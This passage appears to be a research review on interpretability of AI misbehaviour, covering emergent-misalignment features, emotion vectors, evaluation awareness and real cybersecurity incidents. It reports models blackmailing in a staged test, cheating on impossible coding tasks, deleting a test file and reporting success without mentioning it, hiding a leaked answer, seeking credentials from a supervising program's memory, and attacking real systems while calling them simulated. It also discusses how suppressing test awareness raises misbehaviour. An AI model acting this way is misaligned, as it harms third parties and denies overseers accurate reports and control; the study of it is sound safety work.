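Adding a single feature can make an ordinary model misaligned. All ten of Wang and colleagues' features did this in GPT-4o while keeping incoherent answers to 10% or less. Vetter and colleagues found a stronger effect in Gemma 3 27B, where adding a feature for harmful jailbreak personas made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. A feature can therefore have a larger effect when researchers add it than it has in a fine-tuned model, so the 62% does not measure how much the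 feature contributes to emergent misalignment.

A control experiment supports the claim that the features' content matters. In each of three models, the researchers steered with 50 random features drawn from those that fine-tuning had shifted most. At the best strength for each feature, the average rate of misaligned answers was 0.2% or less, compared with 2% to 5% for the features chosen by description. The average for the chosen features is low because only about a fifth of them induced misalignment. The size of a feature's shift during fine-tuning did not predict how well it worked for steering.

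In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) searched for causes more directly. For each feature, they estimated how much less likely a particular answer would become if the feature returned to its average value:

estimated effect = −(g·d)((a − ā)·d)

Here a is the activation, ā is its average over many prompts, and d is the feature's direction. The gradient g measures how small changes to the activation would affect the training loss, which rises as the answer becomes less likely. A feature scores highly only if it is unusually active *and* the answer depends on it. The researchers compared scores for 35 pairs of misaligned and aligned answers to the same prompts. The top 100 features by this score included more that could steer misalignment than the top 100 by change in activity.

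In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested whether the overall change in activations was enough to cause misalignment. They gave the same coding requests to the original Qwen3.5-27B and a version fine-tuned on insecure code, then subtracted the original's average activations from the fine-tuned version's. They added the difference to the original model's activations at four middle layers while it read each prompt and wrote the first three tokens of its reply.

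| Model tested | Harmful answers on StrongREJECT | Harmful answers on HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 0% |
| Fine-tuned on insecure code | 20% | 29% |
| Original, steered with the insecure-code vector | 23% | 35% |
| Original, steered with a vector from secure code | 0% | 0% |

Steering also produced more harmful answers than fine-tuning in each of five other models. The vector came from a model that fine-tuning had already made misaligned, so the experiment shows only that changing the activations can reproduce the harm without changing the weights. Cao and colleagues report that Dunefsky and Cohan (2025) provided more independent evidence by optimising a vector to make a model write vulnerable code. That vector also made the model give harmful answers to unrelated questions.

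Cao and colleagues' controls leave some doubt about what their vector represents. They didn't rescale the secure-code vector to the same length, so it may have disturbed the model less. Random vectors of equal length would be a useful check, since other researchers have found that random vectors can weaken refusal. The two benchmarks also measure whether a model complies with harmful requests. Betley and colleagues distinguished this from emergent misalignment, because their models could still refuse such requests while volunteering harmful views on open-ended questions.

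### Removing the patterns

Wang and colleagues subtracted their ten features from fine-tuned models, which reduced misalignment. Soligo and colleagues removed their direction from many different misaligned models, which made them more aligned. OpenAI got even better results by restoring the assistant-persona feature, which brought misalignment below 1% in every model tested, with less than 1% of answers incoherent. Subtracting the same feature from the original model had only a limited effect, so losing it doesn't seem to be enough to cause misalignment. The feature may act as a safeguard that can override the cause.

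In Vetter and colleagues' Qwen and Gemma 2 models, the features that best induced misalignment could not consistently be used to suppress it across medical, legal and security training. The fine-tuned models' misalignment evidently didn't always depend on these features, even though they could cause it.

The shared direction also failed to transfer to some datasets. Li and colleagues compared directions from versions of Olmo-3.1-32B and found a cosine similarity of 0.77 between the medical-advice and financial-advice directions, but −0.04 between the medical-advice and insecure-code directions. Removing the medical model's own direction reduced its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction instead raised them to 15.3%. Without a specificity control, it is hard to tell whether the insecure-code direction itself caused that increase. Either way, a developer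 who relied on one universal misalignment direction could make a model more misaligned.

Syed's removal tests had better controls but measured a less relevant outcome, whether answers contained unrequested code. Subtracting each small model's direction reduced the number of these answers by 21 to 51 out of 115. Random directions had almost no effect in three of the four models. But an answer with unrequested code is not necessarily harmful, so these results are mainly about how the coding habit spreads. Syed also translated twelve directions from one model family to another, and six of them reduced unrequested code. For all six, at least one type of unrelated direction worked comparably well, so there is little reason to think the models shared a specific mechanism.

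Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, ran the best test of whether training needs particular features to make a model misaligned. They selected 20 features in Llama-3.1-8B that could both cause and reverse misalignment, then fine-tuned the original model with an extra penalty:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × penalty

For a feature that misalignment strengthens, the penalty is max(0, z − z₀)², where z is the feature's activity in the model being trained and z₀ is its activity in the original model. This penalty applies only when training pushes the feature above its original level. For a feature that misalignment weakens, the penalty applies only when training pushes it below that level. The constant λ sets the penalty's weight.

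At one setting, penalising selected features reduced emergent misalignment by 93% on average across six kinds of bad training data. The share of incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and the models became only 4% less likely to give the bad answers they were trained to give. Ustaomeroglu and Qu had selected the features using financial advice alone, so the same features evidently matter for several kinds of data. Penalising random features, or features chosen only because they had changed most, worked less well or not at all.

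Misalignment gradually returned when training continued for more passes through the data, even when the researchers froze all the layers after the penalised one. It disappeared when they replaced that layer's activations with the original model's as the model generated each answer. The misalignment must therefore have depended on other activity in the penalised layer, and a new search found more features there that could steer it. Adding these to the penalty kept misalignment lower. The original 20 features were important early in training, but longer training could produce the same behaviour largely without them.

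### Does "persona" name a mechanism?

According to Wang and colleagues, a model learns to represent many characters from its pre-training text, including malicious ones. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the representations of malicious characters because such characters are likely to give bad advice. They also do many other bad things, so the model becomes misaligned more broadly.

Several findings fit this account. The features existed before fine-tuning, and steering with the toxic-persona feature makes GPT-4o sound like a cartoon villain. Some misaligned versions of o3-mini mentioned playing a "bad boy" in their chains of thought. Syed notes that emergent misalignment largely disappears when the training data gives the insecure code a benign purpose. That purpose would matter if the model were learning what kind of character writes such code, but it shouldn't matter if insecure code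 were enough by itself to cause the misalignment.

Other evidence suggests that "persona" is too neat a name. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic-persona feature made it recommend more illegal acts but did not make it less accurate, whereas steering with a sarcasm feature reduced its accuracy. No fine-tuned model's misbehaviour matched the pattern of any single feature. The feature that Dupre la Tour and Mossing found most effective at causing misalignment was also the most effective at making a model approve of users' beliefs when it shouldn't. It responds to emotionally charged political writing, and they call it "provocative", which describes a tone more than a character. Flattering users also seems inconsistent with a villainous persona.

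Li and colleagues argue more directly against the explanation that fine-tuning creates an evil persona. They compared models fine-tuned on insecure code with the original models instructed to act evil. They reasoned that if fine-tuning had switched the model to a generally evil character, harmfulness should depend on a prompt's distance from the training data in much the same way in both. The table shows the correlations between distance and harmfulness. A strongly negative number means that prompts closer to the insecure code drew more harmful answers.

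| Model | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Told to act evil |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.86 | −0.08 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | −0.64 | −0.28 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | −0.65 | −0.66 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.84 | +0.69 |

The average for models told to act evil combines opposite results in Olmo and Gemma and is close to zero. Li and colleagues take this average as evidence that the instruction and fine-tuning have fundamentally different effects, but in Olmo the instruction produced the same pattern as fine-tuning. The results are evidence against the idea that fine-tuning makes a model equally evil on all prompts, though they don't rule out a persona that becomes more active when a prompt resembles the training data.

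For now, "persona" is best understood as a label for a group of features whose effects researchers have tested, and a plausible hypothesis about why these features occur together. To identify a mechanism, researchers would need to trace how fine-tuning leads to harmful answers through these features, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge may require work on circuits. Attribution comes closest to explaining individual answers, but Dupre la Tour and Mossing averaged it over many pairs, and it only approximates the effect of making a feature less active. The evidence therefore supports the first three of the five claims, with limits on each, but not yet the fourth or fifth.

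### Why training produces broad misalignment

A model could in principle learn to write insecure code without changing in other ways. The persona account explains why strengthening a malicious character would reduce the training loss, but it doesn't explain why training doesn't produce this narrower change instead.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu's experiment shows that a narrow solution is at least possible for bad advice. Llama still learned to give bad financial advice with the 20 features held down, and its training loss was only modestly higher. Zhang and colleagues tried to reach such a solution by changing only the learning schedule, but found no strong example of a model that was better aligned on other subjects while fitting the training data equally well. Soligo and colleagues also argued in a 2026 paper that broad misalignment is easier to induce than the narrow kind. These results suggest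 that ordinary training tends to produce the broad solution because it fits the data slightly better or is easier to reach, but they don't identify what gives it that advantage.

The effect also depends on superficial properties of the data. Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code with the same content, for example by turning an answer about favourite music into a function that returned the same words. The code versions produced much less misalignment, and changing the format reduced the effect by 52.5% on average. Response length also matters. Wang and colleagues found that 35 training steps on secure code almost completely realigned a misaligned GPT-4o. *An Emergent Mirage* also reports rapid recovery at first, but attributes most of it to differences in length between the aligned and misaligned training answers. Once the lengths matched, its models could go through repeated cycles of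 misalignment and realignment.

Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for the origin of the features. The documents that activated them most included descriptions of villains, accounts of coercion and sarcastic political writing. Fine-tuning on more of this material didn't reliably bring out the personas, as might be expected if exposure to it had created them, even after the researchers cleaned up the documents and added a suitable user prompt to each. The highest rate of misaligned answers was 4.6%, in a model that gave incoherent answers 32% of the time.

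GPT-4o-mini also wrote new questions and answers inspired by the same documents. After training on these, Gemma 3 gave misaligned answers up to 10.4% of the time, with less than 10% of its answers incoherent. The rate was 4.0% when the questions and answers were based on random documents and the training settings were the same, so the content of the documents mattered. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach a character the model already knows to its role as an assistant, and that ordinary web text does this poorly. Their experiments don't separate the effect of the question-and-answer format from the effect of model-written wording. To do that, researchers would need harmful answers written by people in the same format.

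## Internal states behind blackmail, cheating and awareness of being tested

Some models blackmail people or cheat in staged tests even though nobody fine-tuned them on bad data first. Anthropic has studied how its models' internal representations of emotions and of being tested affect their behaviour in such tests. Test awareness also makes the results harder to interpret, because a model that behaves well when it recognises a test may behave worse in real use.

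### How Anthropic built and checked emotion vectors

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers listed 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "afraid" and "brooding", and asked the model to write short stories in which characters experienced each emotion. They ran the stories back through the model, recorded its activations and extracted a direction for each emotion, which they call an emotion vector.

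Across a large collection of documents, each vector was most active on passages linked to its emotion. A vector that responded only to emotional words might also pass that test, so the researchers tried prompts that differed only in a number. A user said they had taken a certain dose of Tylenol, a painkiller, and asked for advice. As the dose rose to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" vector became more active just before the model's reply and the "calm" vector became less active.

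When the model chose between pairs of activities from a list of 64, it tended to prefer those that activated vectors for pleasant emotions. Steering with such a vector while the model read an option increased its preference for that option.

Emotion vectors mostly represent whichever emotion matters for the text the model is processing or about to write, so an active vector doesn't necessarily concern the model's own situation. If Claude writes a story about a frightened character, the "afraid" vector can track that character's fear and then return to its earlier level when the story ends.

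### Desperation in the blackmail test

In the blackmail test, the model plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. It learns from company emails that another AI system will soon replace Alex and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. Anthropic ran the test on an early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5 because the released version rarely blackmails.

The "desperate" vector first became active as the model read emails in which the executive begged a colleague to keep quiet. At that point, it represented the desperation in those emails. It became active again as the model wrote its response, and spiked while the model reasoned that only seven minutes remained and decided on blackmail. Its activity returned to normal when the model went back to sending ordinary emails. Averaging the activity over the whole transcript would have mixed the executive's desperation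 with Alex's.

Without steering, the early version chose blackmail 22% of the time across a set of similar scenarios. Adding the "desperate" vector raised the rate, and adding the "calm" vector lowered it. Subtracting "calm" produced some extreme responses, including "IT'S BLACKMAIL OR DEATH. I CHOOSE BLACKMAIL."

Adding calm lowered the blackmail rate, so the results don't simply show that any change to the model's internal state makes blackmail more likely. Like desperation, moderate amounts of anger increased blackmail, but large amounts led the model to expose the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. Subtracting "nervous" also increased blackmail. Nervousness is unpleasant, as desperation is, so a single scale from pleasant to unpleasant can't account for all these effects.

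Steering alone can't show how much of the original 22% depended on desperation. That would take ablation or patching.

*Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state*, a case study of the open model Gemma 3 12B, found that the model's activations signalled whether it would blackmail an executive. The model did so in about two-thirds of runs on a single prompt. Because the prompt never changed, differences between prompts can't explain why the decision was readable. Standard steering methods had little success using this signal to change the model's behaviour, but steering along a nearby direction, from "desperate" to "calm", could make blackmail more or less frequent. The decision signal may have resulted from the choice without helping to cause it, or the standard methods may have been unsuited to it.

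### Desperation and cheating on impossible tasks

Anthropic also gave Sonnet 4.5 programming tasks that it could not complete honestly. In one, the function it wrote had to add up a list of numbers in an impossibly short time. Its first solution was correct but too slow. It then noticed that the test lists all shared a mathematical property, and wrote a shortcut that passed the tests but would fail on other lists.

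Activation of the "desperate" vector was low during the first attempt, rose after each failure and spiked when the model considered cheating. It fell once the shortcut passed. Repeated failure could have caused both this pattern and the cheating, so the researchers steered the model on a set of similar tasks to test whether the vector itself affected cheating. Adding the "desperate" vector increased cheating, and adding the "calm" vector reduced it.

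Reducing calm made the model cheat more, and it wrote capitalised outbursts and openly wondered whether it was supposed to cheat. Increasing desperation raised cheating just as much, but the model's reasoning sometimes read as composed and methodical. A reviewer who looked for signs of distress in the text would miss such cases.

Activation of the "desperate" vector doesn't always lead to cheating. It rose with repeated failure in two sessions described in Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, but only one ended in a misleading answer. In the first, a broken tool returned no output, and the vector built up gradually as the model tried 847 times to get a result, using increasingly unusual workarounds. The model then drafted an apology for being unable to answer. In the second, the model tried to prove an inequality that could not be proved. The vector rose through the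 failed attempts and fell when the model settled for a trivial case, and the model eventually presented an incorrect proof with confidence.

Anthropic describes the vectors as part of "functional emotions", meaning patterns of expression and behaviour that resemble human emotions and depend on internal representations of those emotions. It says the findings don't show whether a language model has any subjective experience, and it does not claim that Claude feels desperate.

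*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) disputes part of this weaker claim. It argues that the neural activity accompanying an emotion varies in humans, whereas Anthropic found consistent, separate patterns. Emotions in biological systems also reorganise attention, decision speed and motivation, while Claude's representations only modulate its output. These objections concern whether "emotion" is the right word, not the evidence that steering with the vectors changes how often the model cheats.

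### Calm before destructive actions

The strongest activation evidence about rule-breaking in the 2026 system cards comes from Mythos Preview, in which the emotions had nearly the opposite effect. Anthropic collected its staff's sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent, in which the agent had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files it hadn't been asked to delete or overwriting another developer's work. The researchers cut each transcript just before the destructive action and resampled what an early version of Mythos Preview would do next.

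They steered these continuations with a large panel of emotion vectors, persona vectors and sparse autoencoder features. Three groups had reliable effects:

| Vectors added | Private reasoning before acting | Destructive actions |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasant emotions, such as "peaceful" and "relaxed" | Less | More |
| Unpleasant emotions, such as frustration and paranoia | More | Fewer |
| Careful characters, such as "perfectionist" and "cautious" | More | Fewer |

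The researchers steered in both directions and calculated confidence intervals across scenarios. They also compared unsteered transcripts in which the model took a destructive action with similar ones in which it stopped to reason instead. On average, in the steps before a destructive action, vectors for pleasant emotions were more active and vectors for unpleasant emotions and careful characters were less active. This makes it less likely that the steering results came from luck in choosing among many vectors, and suggests that the vectors also matter without steering.

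The comparison between unsteered runs is limited because the model paused to reason in every harmless run. The vectors may therefore predict whether it will pause rather than whether its next action will be destructive. The two are closely related, since reasoning generally made destructive actions less likely. Anthropic suspects that pleasant emotions push the model to act at once, while unpleasant ones push it to stop and think. Researchers could test this by steering the model while keeping the amount of reasoning fixed. Steering with random vectors of the same size would help show how much of the effect is specific to emotions.

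These results come from a different model and a different kind of misbehaviour, so they don't contradict the findings on desperation. Anthropic says many of the destructive actions happened without much apparent reflection, and a push towards caution could prevent those. In the impossible programming tasks, by contrast, the model had already tried honest solutions and was looking for another way to pass. A developer who added calm to reduce cheating might therefore increase destructive actions elsewhere.

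### A feature that promotes a risky action and its refusal

In one Claude Code session, a user asked Mythos Preview to submit a signed code change, but the model lacked the credentials to sign it. When it reported this, the user replied, "But you did it before!" The model then searched the system for credentials and finally tried to extract them from the memory of the program supervising it.

A sparse autoencoder feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active on and off throughout, and peaked when the model suggested tools for reading the memory. Adding the feature made the model much less likely to search for credentials, because it flagged the task as unsafe and refused. Subtracting the feature also made the search less likely, but in that case the model never considered searching for credentials and pursued the task by ordinary means.

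In some other settings, moderate amounts of such a feature increased misbehaviour and larger amounts caused refusals. Anthropic's explanation is that these features represent both an action and its negative connotations, so a small increase prompts the model to consider the action, while a large one makes it treat the action as wrong. The ten emotion vectors most similar to the "unsafe and risky code" feature all represented unpleasant, intense emotions, which fits this account, although the highest cosine similarity was only 0.13.

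The feature's activity thus doesn't show in which direction it shifts the model's behaviour. The effect of steering with the same feature also often changed during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. This made it hard for Anthropic to attribute changes in behaviour to changes in how active a feature was. Searching the training data for key phrases sometimes gave a clearer explanation, because some examples had directly reinforced very similar behaviour.

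### Signs of concealment

In rare cases, early versions of Mythos Preview also hid what they had done. One had instructions not to read certain database records because they contained the answer to its task. While fixing an unrelated problem, it wrote a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. The model submitted that number without disclosing that it had seen the answer. It also widened the margin of error it reported, reasoning that the range should look "tight but not implausibly tight".

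No worrying features were active when the model wrote the search, which suggests it saw the answer by accident. Features for cheating and for having privileged information became active once the answer appeared. As the model chose the margin of error, features for avoiding suspicion and strategic manipulation were active, and the natural language autoencoder (NLA) described an attempt to keep plausible deniability.

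The written reasoning already revealed much of this plan. The activations are most informative about the search itself, since an accident and a deliberate leak might have produced the same transcript. This evidence would be stronger if researchers had first shown that the features reliably become active during deliberate leaks.

In another episode, during training, the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its solution broke a different test, so it deleted that test's file and later reported success without mentioning the deletion. It never wrote about being graded, but NLA explanations mentioned a grader at roughly a tenth of the tokens and included a worry about being "penalized for deleting tests". The researchers found no matching sparse autoencoder feature and suspected that their autoencoder was too small to have learned one.

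According to the system prompt, most of the reward would come from fixing the tests, so grading was relevant to the task, and the repeated NLA explanations make it likely that the model represented it. But Anthropic didn't test whether this representation affected the deletion, so the model might have deleted the file without it.

### Suppressing test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic tested the effects of evaluation awareness in 2025, before it released Sonnet 4.5. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that features for "fake or suspicious content" and for AI safety grew stronger during training and were active on emails from the blackmail test. The model's behaviour in such tests also improved, perhaps because it had become better behaved in general, or perhaps because it had learned to recognise the tests.

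To separate these possibilities, the researchers suppressed features and directions related to being tested. One direction came from contrasting a statement that the assistant was undergoing a simulated test with a statement that it was talking to a user. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports that suppression consistently made the model mention testing less often, but its effect on behaviour depended on the test:

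- In staged scenarios that offered an opportunity to misbehave, suppressing some of the directions increased misaligned actions. The rate never exceeded that of the older Claude Sonnet 4, about 11%.
- In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, the unsteered model always mentioned that it was being tested and never misbehaved. With suppression, it misbehaved in at most a few of the 50. Sonnet 4 did so more than 40% of the time.
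- In scenarios about financial crime, the unsteered model mentioned testing 10% of the time and never misbehaved. Suppression left the rate of misbehaviour at zero.

The research-sabotage result is compatible with suppression having no effect. If three misaligned runs were distributed at random across two groups of 50, all three would fall in the same group about a quarter of the time.

In one staged scenario, Sonnet 4.5 played an assistant that had been sharing its company's secrets and could delete the evidence before an inspection. It normally refused and didn't mention a test. When Anthropic suppressed the testing direction, the model deleted the files as part of its routine work. The original refusal may have depended partly on unspoken awareness of being tested. But the steered model deleted the files without reasoning about it, which is unusual when it misbehaves without steering,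 and Anthropic acknowledges that the steering might have impaired its reasoning.

The researchers then used 50 longer scenarios in which another model plays the user and sets up the situation. Suppressing the "fake or suspicious content" feature increased several kinds of worrying behaviour, and the strongest effects were significantly larger than those of suppressing random features at the same strength. In one scenario, Sonnet 4.5 managed mining equipment in the Democratic Republic of Congo and found that toxic runoff was reaching villages. It normally replied that the scenario looked like a test and declined to take part. With the feature suppressed, it kept maximising production and described the harm to villagers as a manageable trade-off.

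The results with random features make it unlikely that general damage explains the whole effect. The suppressed patterns may also contain information about ethics, though Anthropic considers this less likely because the contrasting statements didn't mention good or bad behaviour. The patterns could also represent a general suspicion of the user. A less suspicious model would be more willing to follow harmful instructions, whether or not it had thought about being tested. This possibility fits the results, because the increases came mainly from the model passively complying with such instructions and giving in to leading scenarios.

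Natural variation in the features explained little of the model's behaviour. The researchers took ten responses to each of 100 staged scenarios from an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5. Among responses that didn't mention testing, the features predicted misalignment better than chance, but only weakly, and they did even worse when the researchers used only the prompt. The steering results show that test awareness can restrain the model, but the prediction results suggest that it explains only a small part of why some responses are misaligned and others are not.

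Anthropic thinks the model could have behaved this way without trying to fool its evaluators. Recognising a test might remind it of its ethical principles.

### Reading unspoken awareness in Claude Opus 4.6

Counting explicit mentions of testing can miss awareness that a model never writes down. For their audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA to look for this unwritten awareness in seven tests of alignment and nine tests of ability. In each transcript, they selected 50 random tokens from the model's responses and had a grader read the NLA explanation of each one. If any explanation referred to an evaluation, they counted the transcript as showing awareness. The grader agreed with human judgements on 97% of 186 explanations.

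By this measure, awareness exceeded 5% in 10 of the 16 tests, and in seven of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested. The method also flagged two of 50 transcripts from real Claude Code sessions. Both were about designing evaluations, so these flags may not have been errors in the usual sense.

The percentages don't measure how confident the model was that it was being tested. They also depend on the decision to use 50 tokens. If each token independently has a 0.1% chance of a positive explanation, the chance that at least one of 50 is positive is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5%. If the chance per token is 1%, that rises to about 39%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare tests or conditions.

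The blackmail test shows that the method can also miss awareness. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail an engineer and never mentioned a test, while an NLA explanation read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Across the whole blackmail test, though, the model mentioned testing more often than the NLA detected it. The mentions took up a small part of very long responses, so random tokens usually fell outside them. Even the explanations for tokens right beside a mention often didn't refer to testing.

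Nobody can observe a model's belief directly, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed when the belief should have changed. They compared tests with real use, and they also steered Opus 4.6 towards and away from test awareness in six of the tests. The measure rose and fell as expected in all six. This second check is partly circular, because the steering adds a test-awareness direction to the same activations that the NLA reads. The NLA could detect the added direction even if it couldn't detect awareness that arose naturally.

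The third check avoids that problem. The researchers had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 tests to look more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice question about a chemical compound became a message from someone who had just made the compound in a laboratory and wanted help identifying it. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11 tests, although some of the differences were within the margin of error.

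The rewriting also changed the format, and format is what misled the probe that Devbunova tested. Some explanations that counted as awareness only named a style of question, such as "Consistent with swebench task format", which refers to a programming benchmark. The model may represent that a question resembles one from a benchmark without representing that anyone is testing it now. For the tests of ability, the measure may therefore reflect the content of the prompt more than a belief about the model's own situation. This objection applies less to the explanation in the blackmail transcript, because it concerned the purpose of the scenario.

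Together, the checks are good evidence that the NLA detects test-related information that the model doesn't state. They don't show that this information changed the model's choices. Opus 4.6 might have declined to blackmail the engineer even if it had believed the scenario was real.

### Testing the effect again in Claude Mythos Preview

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic combined NLA readings with steering. In automated audits, where a second model set up difficult situations, 7.6% of Mythos Preview's turns showed evaluation awareness and another 9.4% were ambiguous. Most of this awareness was unspoken. In 465 ordinary Claude Code transcripts, only seven of about 2,700 turns showed any. However, coding sessions rarely involve stakes as high as those in the audits, and real situations that resemble the audits might produce more false readings.

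A difference-of-means probe for test awareness was noisy, and its results agreed only weakly with the NLA's. The researchers had more confidence in transcripts that both methods flagged. In one of these, a user asked the model to buy highly enriched uranium on an illegal marketplace. The model refused and reasoned about nuclear proliferation, while NLA explanations described a safety evaluation. Mythos Preview did not score obviously differently on the kinds of scenario that most often triggered unspoken awareness than on others.

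The steering experiments used an earlier version of the model and three directions: being tested, being monitored and behaving differently when observed. As controls, the researchers used directions from unrelated pairs of sentences, such as a sentence about a train arriving at a station and one about a train leaving it. They set the steering strength at about the highest level that kept unusual outputs negligible.

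Suppressing each of the three directions moderately increased misaligned behaviour, while suppressing the random directions had smaller or statistically insignificant effects. Cooperation with users who wanted to misuse the model increased the most. Deception increased slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it. Even with suppression, the model misbehaved less often than unsteered Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

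These results make it less likely that Mythos Preview had a strong tendency to deceive people that it hid whenever it recognised a test. They can't rule that out, because suppression might not remove the belief that matters. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) says there is no direct evidence that the method would reliably reveal misalignment that appears only in realistic situations. It cites a 2025 paper by Hua and colleagues as some support for the general approach, but says that nobody has shown how well those findings apply to Anthropic's tests. Anthropic didn't use suppression in its most realistic audits, which gave the model real tools and sometimes copies of the company's code. Its evidence about behaviour outside tests comes mainly from monitoring its staff's real use of the model.

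## Explaining a real incident after the event

A model can also mistake a real environment for a test. In 2026, some of Anthropic's models attacked real systems while writing that the environment was simulated. Researchers had to work out from the transcripts whether the models had made an honest mistake.

### The incidents and the explanation Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents that happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and find secret data. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

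Claude Mythos 5 uploaded the malicious package to PyPI, then used leaked credentials from one of the 15 affected systems to enter a security company's database. An internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, lost contact with its assigned target and broke into an unrelated organisation's system. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 entered an outside system after trying and failing to abandon an impossible task. Anthropic found the Opus 4.6 incident after the others and has studied it less closely.

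In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures. The models had instructions saying they were offline, such exercises often include realistic details, and the models repeatedly called the internet a simulation in their chains of thought. But the July post also contained evidence against this view. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026, which was correct.

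In September, Anthropic blamed two faults in the models. *Biased reasoning* means interpreting evidence selectively, in ways that justify carrying on. *Recklessness* means continuing a task even when this could cause harm.

Claude models' written reasoning already warranted some caution. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error that exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function during the training of Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and an earlier Mythos model. Such training could teach a model to write reasoning that scores well, whether or not it reflects how the model chooses its actions. Mythos 5 is a later model, so this error doesn't show that its reasoning was unreliable.

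### Four explanations and their predictions

At least four explanations fit a transcript in which Mythos 5 writes that the internet is simulated and then uploads the package. They lead to different predictions about what researchers should find.

| Explanation | Result of adding evidence that the internet is real | Result of stating outright that it is real | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake: the model weighed the evidence fairly but reached the wrong conclusion | Fewer attacks | The model stops | Consistent with the written reasoning |
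| Biased reasoning: a tendency to continue the task distorts how the model interprets evidence | Little change, because the model explains the evidence away | The model probably stops | Perhaps some signs of doubt |
| Pretence: the model represents its targets as real but writes that they are simulated | Little change while the pretence remains plausible | The model may stop, because the pretence no longer works | Clear signs that the targets are real |
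| Indifference: the model would attack in either case | No change | No change | No particular prediction |

The explanations can overlap. A model might begin with an honest mistake, for example, and later ignore evidence that it was wrong.

### How Mythos 5 interpreted the evidence

Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs that its tools had returned during the incident, one at a time and without any context. The copies judged that 79% of them probably came from real systems. During the run itself, the model's reasoning had clearly treated such evidence as real in only three cases, or about 1%. It described the outputs as part of the simulation in 72% of cases and ignored the question in 27%. (Three cases are 1% of about 300, so these percentages apparently don't cover all 1,881 actions in the session.)

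The difference between 79% and 1% probably overstates the bias. Anthropic asked the copies directly whether each output was real, whereas the original model commented on this only when it considered the question. The original model had also read that there was no internet access, which was a good reason to expect a simulation, and the copies had not. Someone who weighed the evidence fairly might therefore have dismissed the first few signs that the outputs were real, but should have increasingly doubted that it was a simulation as those signs accumulated.

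Mythos 5 instead became less doubtful. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. The model acknowledged that they might in about 88% of answers shortly after it committed to the upload. The figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400. It later rose to about 40% after a *compaction*, in which a summary replaces earlier parts of a transcript to save space. An earlier compaction had come just before the fall to near zero, so the answers may have depended heavily on what each summary contained.

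The model's answers also depended on who would supposedly read them. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of ordinary answers, and in 27% when Anthropic described the question as a private note that operators would not see. When the model acknowledged possible harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, it withdrew the acknowledgement and insisted that the environment was simulated. It stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7%.

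These contradictions show that at least some of the answers weren't honest reports of a stable belief. The model may have been pretending, or it may have had no settled belief and answered differently depending on how the question was worded. Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being misleading.

### Resampling from edited transcripts

Anthropic tested whether evidence that the situation was real affected the model's actions by editing the transcript and resampling from two points. At action 58, the model was exploring its surroundings and had not yet done anything harmful. At action 67, it was about to commit to uploading the package. The researchers made the latest information look more real or more simulated, or left it unchanged, and then let the model continue for five turns.

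This experiment tests whether the edit changes the model's behaviour, because everything before the edit is the same in each condition. If the model attacks less often after one edit, and the difference is too large to be chance, the edit must be the cause. The comparison is also less sensitive to errors by the model that grades the results, since a grader that is slightly too strict will be too strict in every condition. But the experiment changes the text that the model reads, so it can't show which activation pattern produces the effect.

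At action 67, evidence that its target was real raised the share of continuations in which Mythos 5 wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of continuations. At action 58, it did so in between 74% and 89% of continuations in all three conditions, with no significant differences. In one continuation, the model noted that it seemed to have reached the real package index and wrote that it was "proceeding regardless". If the model had made an honest mistake, it should have attacked less often as it came to suspect that the target was real, so these results count against that explanation.

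The effect was much larger when Anthropic added a line stating outright that the host was in fact live on the public internet. Mythos 5 then never uploaded the package by its original route, but in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated way to upload it instead. This is strong evidence against complete indifference, although the line might also have hinted that the upload was forbidden.

The effect of explicit reminders about the limits of the task faded quickly. The model stopped in 90% of continuations when the reminder was the last thing in its context, in 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier, and in none without a reminder. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which a model's recent actions make it more likely to continue in the same way. If so, the model could have kept attacking even if it had no hidden representation of its targets as real.

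### Activation evidence about Mythos 5

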